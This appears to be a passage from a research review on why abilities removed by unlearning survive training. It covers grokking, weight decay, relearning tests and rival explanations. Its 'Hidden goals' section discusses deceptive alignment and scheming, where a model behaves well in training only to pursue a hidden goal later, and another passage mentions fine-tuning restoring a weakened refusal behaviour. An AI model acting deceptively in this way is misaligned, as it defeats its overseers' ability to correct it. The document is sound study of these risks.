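The clearest examples of training removing a network's old mechanisms come from research on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It memorised the examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000, it built a general method based on waves of a few frequencies.

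To track the memorised solution, they deleted those frequencies from the network's output and measured how well it did on the training examples. Performance on this test got worse while the general method was forming, which suggests the network was relying less on memory. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, in a phase they call cleanup, the weights shrank sharply and accuracy on new examples rose. They attribute this to weight decay, which favours the general method because that method needs smaller weights. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the same phases in a network that learned a different mathematical operation, where the general method took until about pass 87,000 to form.

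Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, tested a more specific version of this account. They call a circuit (a mechanism inside a network) efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. Training minimises

L = L_data + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

so weight decay, with strength α, shifts weight from inefficient circuits to efficient ones. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every extra example, but a general rule doesn't. The general rule should therefore be more efficient above some critical amount of data, and memorisation should be more efficient below it.

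This led them to predict that a network could lose a general rule it had already learned. They trained networks to perfect accuracy on the full dataset, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on new examples fell almost to zero. As the theory predicted, the strength of the weight decay didn't change the final accuracy, because it doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

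The network lost the rule without any training on a forget set, because memorising could now fit the data with smaller weights than the rule could. If small weights count as simple, simplicity bias removed an ability here, which is the opposite of what the four-premise argument requires.

But Varma and colleagues measured accuracy, not how quickly the networks could relearn the rule. In a simplified version of their theory, the less efficient circuit either disappears or keeps a small weight, depending on how the output scales with the weights. Some of the apparent loss of the rule might therefore have been suppression. They also relied on explicit weight decay. They suspect that the implicit regularisation of gradient descent has a similar effect, because other researchers have seen slow grokking without weight decay.

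Weight decay is also hard to use for cleaning up a network, because its effect depends on when it is applied and how strong it is. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports an experiment that applied the same total decay at different stages of training. Decay in the first quarter had no effect, leaving accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem at 15.1%. Decay in the second quarter raised it to 93.1%, about as high as with weaker decay throughout training. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) describes networks that learned a task and then, under very strong decay, fell back to guessing even on their training data. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also reports that performance on new examples collapsed late in training, depending on the decay setting.

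The type of weight decay also matters. Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its usual size, and an older form of weight decay adds the decay term to the gradient before this division. If a weight receives no other gradient, the division turns even a tiny decay term into a full-sized step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 2,000 steps. AdamW applies the decay separately, so with a decay setting of 0.1 the same weight would take about 693,000 steps to halve.

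Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that a neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large compared with terms like this one. In a 30-million-weight language model, the older form of decay left 24% of MLP neurons nearly unused, compared with 0.9% for AdamW. They did not study unlearning, but their result suggests that the older form might remove a suppressed ability much faster than AdamW would. Neither form would disable neurons that other text keeps in use.

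### Is undoing the addition easier?

Removed abilities usually return faster than a comparable model learns them for the first time, but fine-tuning doesn't always bring them back by undoing the removal. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to weaken an internal direction involved in refusing requests. Fine-tuning later restored 69% of the lost behaviour, but the measure of how far the direction had regained its old strength was only 0.010. Fine-tuning had changed the weights along that direction more than along random ones, but the change was nearly at right angles to the one that would have reversed the edit. It seems to have restored the behaviour in a different way. But in Kodama and colleagues' networks, recovery largely retraced the path of the removal.

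Fast relearning can also come from spare capacity rather than stored knowledge. Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition and then on subtraction. A network with many nearly unused neurons learned subtraction in about 650 passes, compared with 1,410 for a new network. When they deleted those neurons first, learning took about 1,200 passes, even though the deletion hadn't affected addition, so much of the head start came from spare capacity. This is another reason to compare an unlearned model with one that had the same training except for the forget set, since that model should have similar spare capacity.

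Some influence of earlier training may be stored in the optimiser rather than the weights. Optimisers such as Adam keep a running average of past gradients. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) reports that this average can carry the effect of earlier data when the model's output shows no sign of it, and that later updates can pass that effect into the model. Someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get this average, but a developer who resumes training with it might misread the result of a relearning test.

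### Rival explanations

Several other explanations could account for the same persistence, but they differ on what should happen to the removed ability when researchers change the training. The table gives the prediction that seems to follow from each.

| Explanation | Different optimiser | More weight decay | Longer removal training | Greater distance from old weights | Unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
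| Simplicity bias, with a gate as the simplest solution | More survives if the bias is stronger | More survives, if small weights count as simple | No change | No separate effect | Ability returns, because nothing requires the gate |
| Bias towards small change | More survives if the optimiser changes the model less | Less survives | Less survives while the weights keep moving | Less survives | Ability returns if training disturbs the gate |
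| No gradient reaches unused parts | Less survives with random steps | Unused parts fade | No change without decay | Only movement in unused directions matters | Ability and gate both stay |
| Features shared with retained abilities | Little effect | Shared parts survive | Little effect | Retained abilities suffer too | Ability returns if the data uses the shared parts |
| Objective penalises only outputs | Little effect | Hidden parts fade | No change once the outputs comply | No separate effect | No clear prediction |
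| Knowledge stored redundantly | Depends on how widely it spreads knowledge | Idle copies fade | Less survives as training reaches more copies | Less survives as more copies suffer damage | An idle copy may take over |

The results on how far the weights moved favour the bias towards small change. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, the methods that moved the weights least were the easiest to reverse, and adding noise to the weights made removal last longer. Penalising large weights also made it last longer, which is the opposite of what simplicity bias predicts if a gate is the simplest solution. The network that learned a formal grammar needed more steps to relearn the deleted rules after a longer removal run, which also fits the bias towards small change, although redundant storage would predict the same result.

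In a linear model, the weights stay close to their starting point because unused directions receive no gradient, so these two explanations partly overlap. But the lack of gradients can't explain why training on school mathematics undid RMU's suppression of biology. Shared features fit this result better, and so does a gate that unrelated training easily disturbs. Simplicity bias also predicts the recovery.

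Penalising only a model's outputs does not directly train it to remove hidden knowledge, but knowledge also survives RMU, which penalises internal activations. Networks distilled from random weights learn only from another model's outputs, yet they relearn the removed ability slowly. Training only on outputs therefore seems to contribute to persistence mainly when the network already contains the mechanisms behind that ability.

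Redundant storage is harder to assess. Anthropic's researchers had to disable dozens or hundreds of neurons to delete most of the facts they tested, so some facts seem to be spread widely. Sager and colleagues showed that training can control this spread without changing the method a network uses. They gave every neuron in one layer a gradient of the same size, and the network spread its addition over about 254 of 256 neurons instead of 154. When they deleted the most important neurons one at a time, accuracy stayed above 50% until they had removed 61 neurons, compared with 23 in the ordinary network.

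This creates a problem for the test suggested in the first section, which is meant to change only the strength of simplicity bias. A new optimiser may change that strength, but it also changes how far the weights move and, if the experiment includes pretraining, can change how widely knowledge is spread across the network. Lang and colleagues found that removal lasted longer with an optimiser that takes random steps, and any of the first three explanations in the table could account for that.

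### Hidden goals

In AI alignment research, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) makes a related argument about goals. Hubinger considers a hypothetical model that behaves well in training only because doing so helps it pursue a hidden goal later. He analyses both the case where the result depends heavily on the path training takes and the case where training finds much the same simple solution whatever the path.

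Simplicity matters mainly in the second case. A model that shares its developers' aims has to encode those aims, which may be complicated, whereas almost any long-term goal would give a deceptive model a reason to behave well, so training could produce a very simple one. Persistence comes up in the first case and has a different cause. Once a model behaves well whatever its goal is, changing the goal no longer improves its performance, so gradient descent no longer pushes it to change. Hubinger says such goals have "crystallized", but makes an exception for updates due to regularisation. Weight decay, which removed memorised solutions in the grokking experiments, is one source of such updates.

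Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, questions several steps in the simplicity argument. "Simple" could mean that the model's algorithm would make a short computer program, or that it uses few of the network's parameters, and the two can differ. He also thinks a simpler goal would save very few parameters. A capable model has to represent its developers' aims anyway in order to understand the world, so the only saving would be in specifying which concept to pursue. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

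His most relevant objection is that strong selection for simplicity conflicts with the idea that goals crystallise. If training kept favouring simpler goals, it would keep weakening a hidden goal that wasn't already as simple as possible. The same reasoning applies to a suppressed ability, perhaps more strongly, because a hidden goal of this kind still motivates the model's good behaviour, while an ability behind a gate may do nothing.

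In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the related argument that deceptive models are likely because so many different goals could motivate deception. Their criticism concerns whether such goals would arise, not whether they would persist.

### The missing experiment

No study has isolated the cause of the persistence. Lee and colleagues come closest, because they changed the starting weights and kept the target outputs the same, but they didn't vary the strength of simplicity bias. The grokking experiments varied weight decay but didn't test whether a lost ability was easy to relearn. Xiao and colleagues succeeded in steering removal away from the strongest directions, which is some evidence for a link with simplicity bias, but their method also changed which information the removal targeted.

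A better test would start several unlearning runs from the same model and vary only how strongly training favours one stated kind of simplicity. Researchers would compare runs that matched in how much they suppressed the ability, how much they damaged other abilities and how far they moved the weights. They would retrain each model on the removed material and compare it with a model that had never learned that material. If the ability returned faster in the matched runs with a stronger bias towards simplicity, that bias would explain some of the persistence that the bias towards small change does not.
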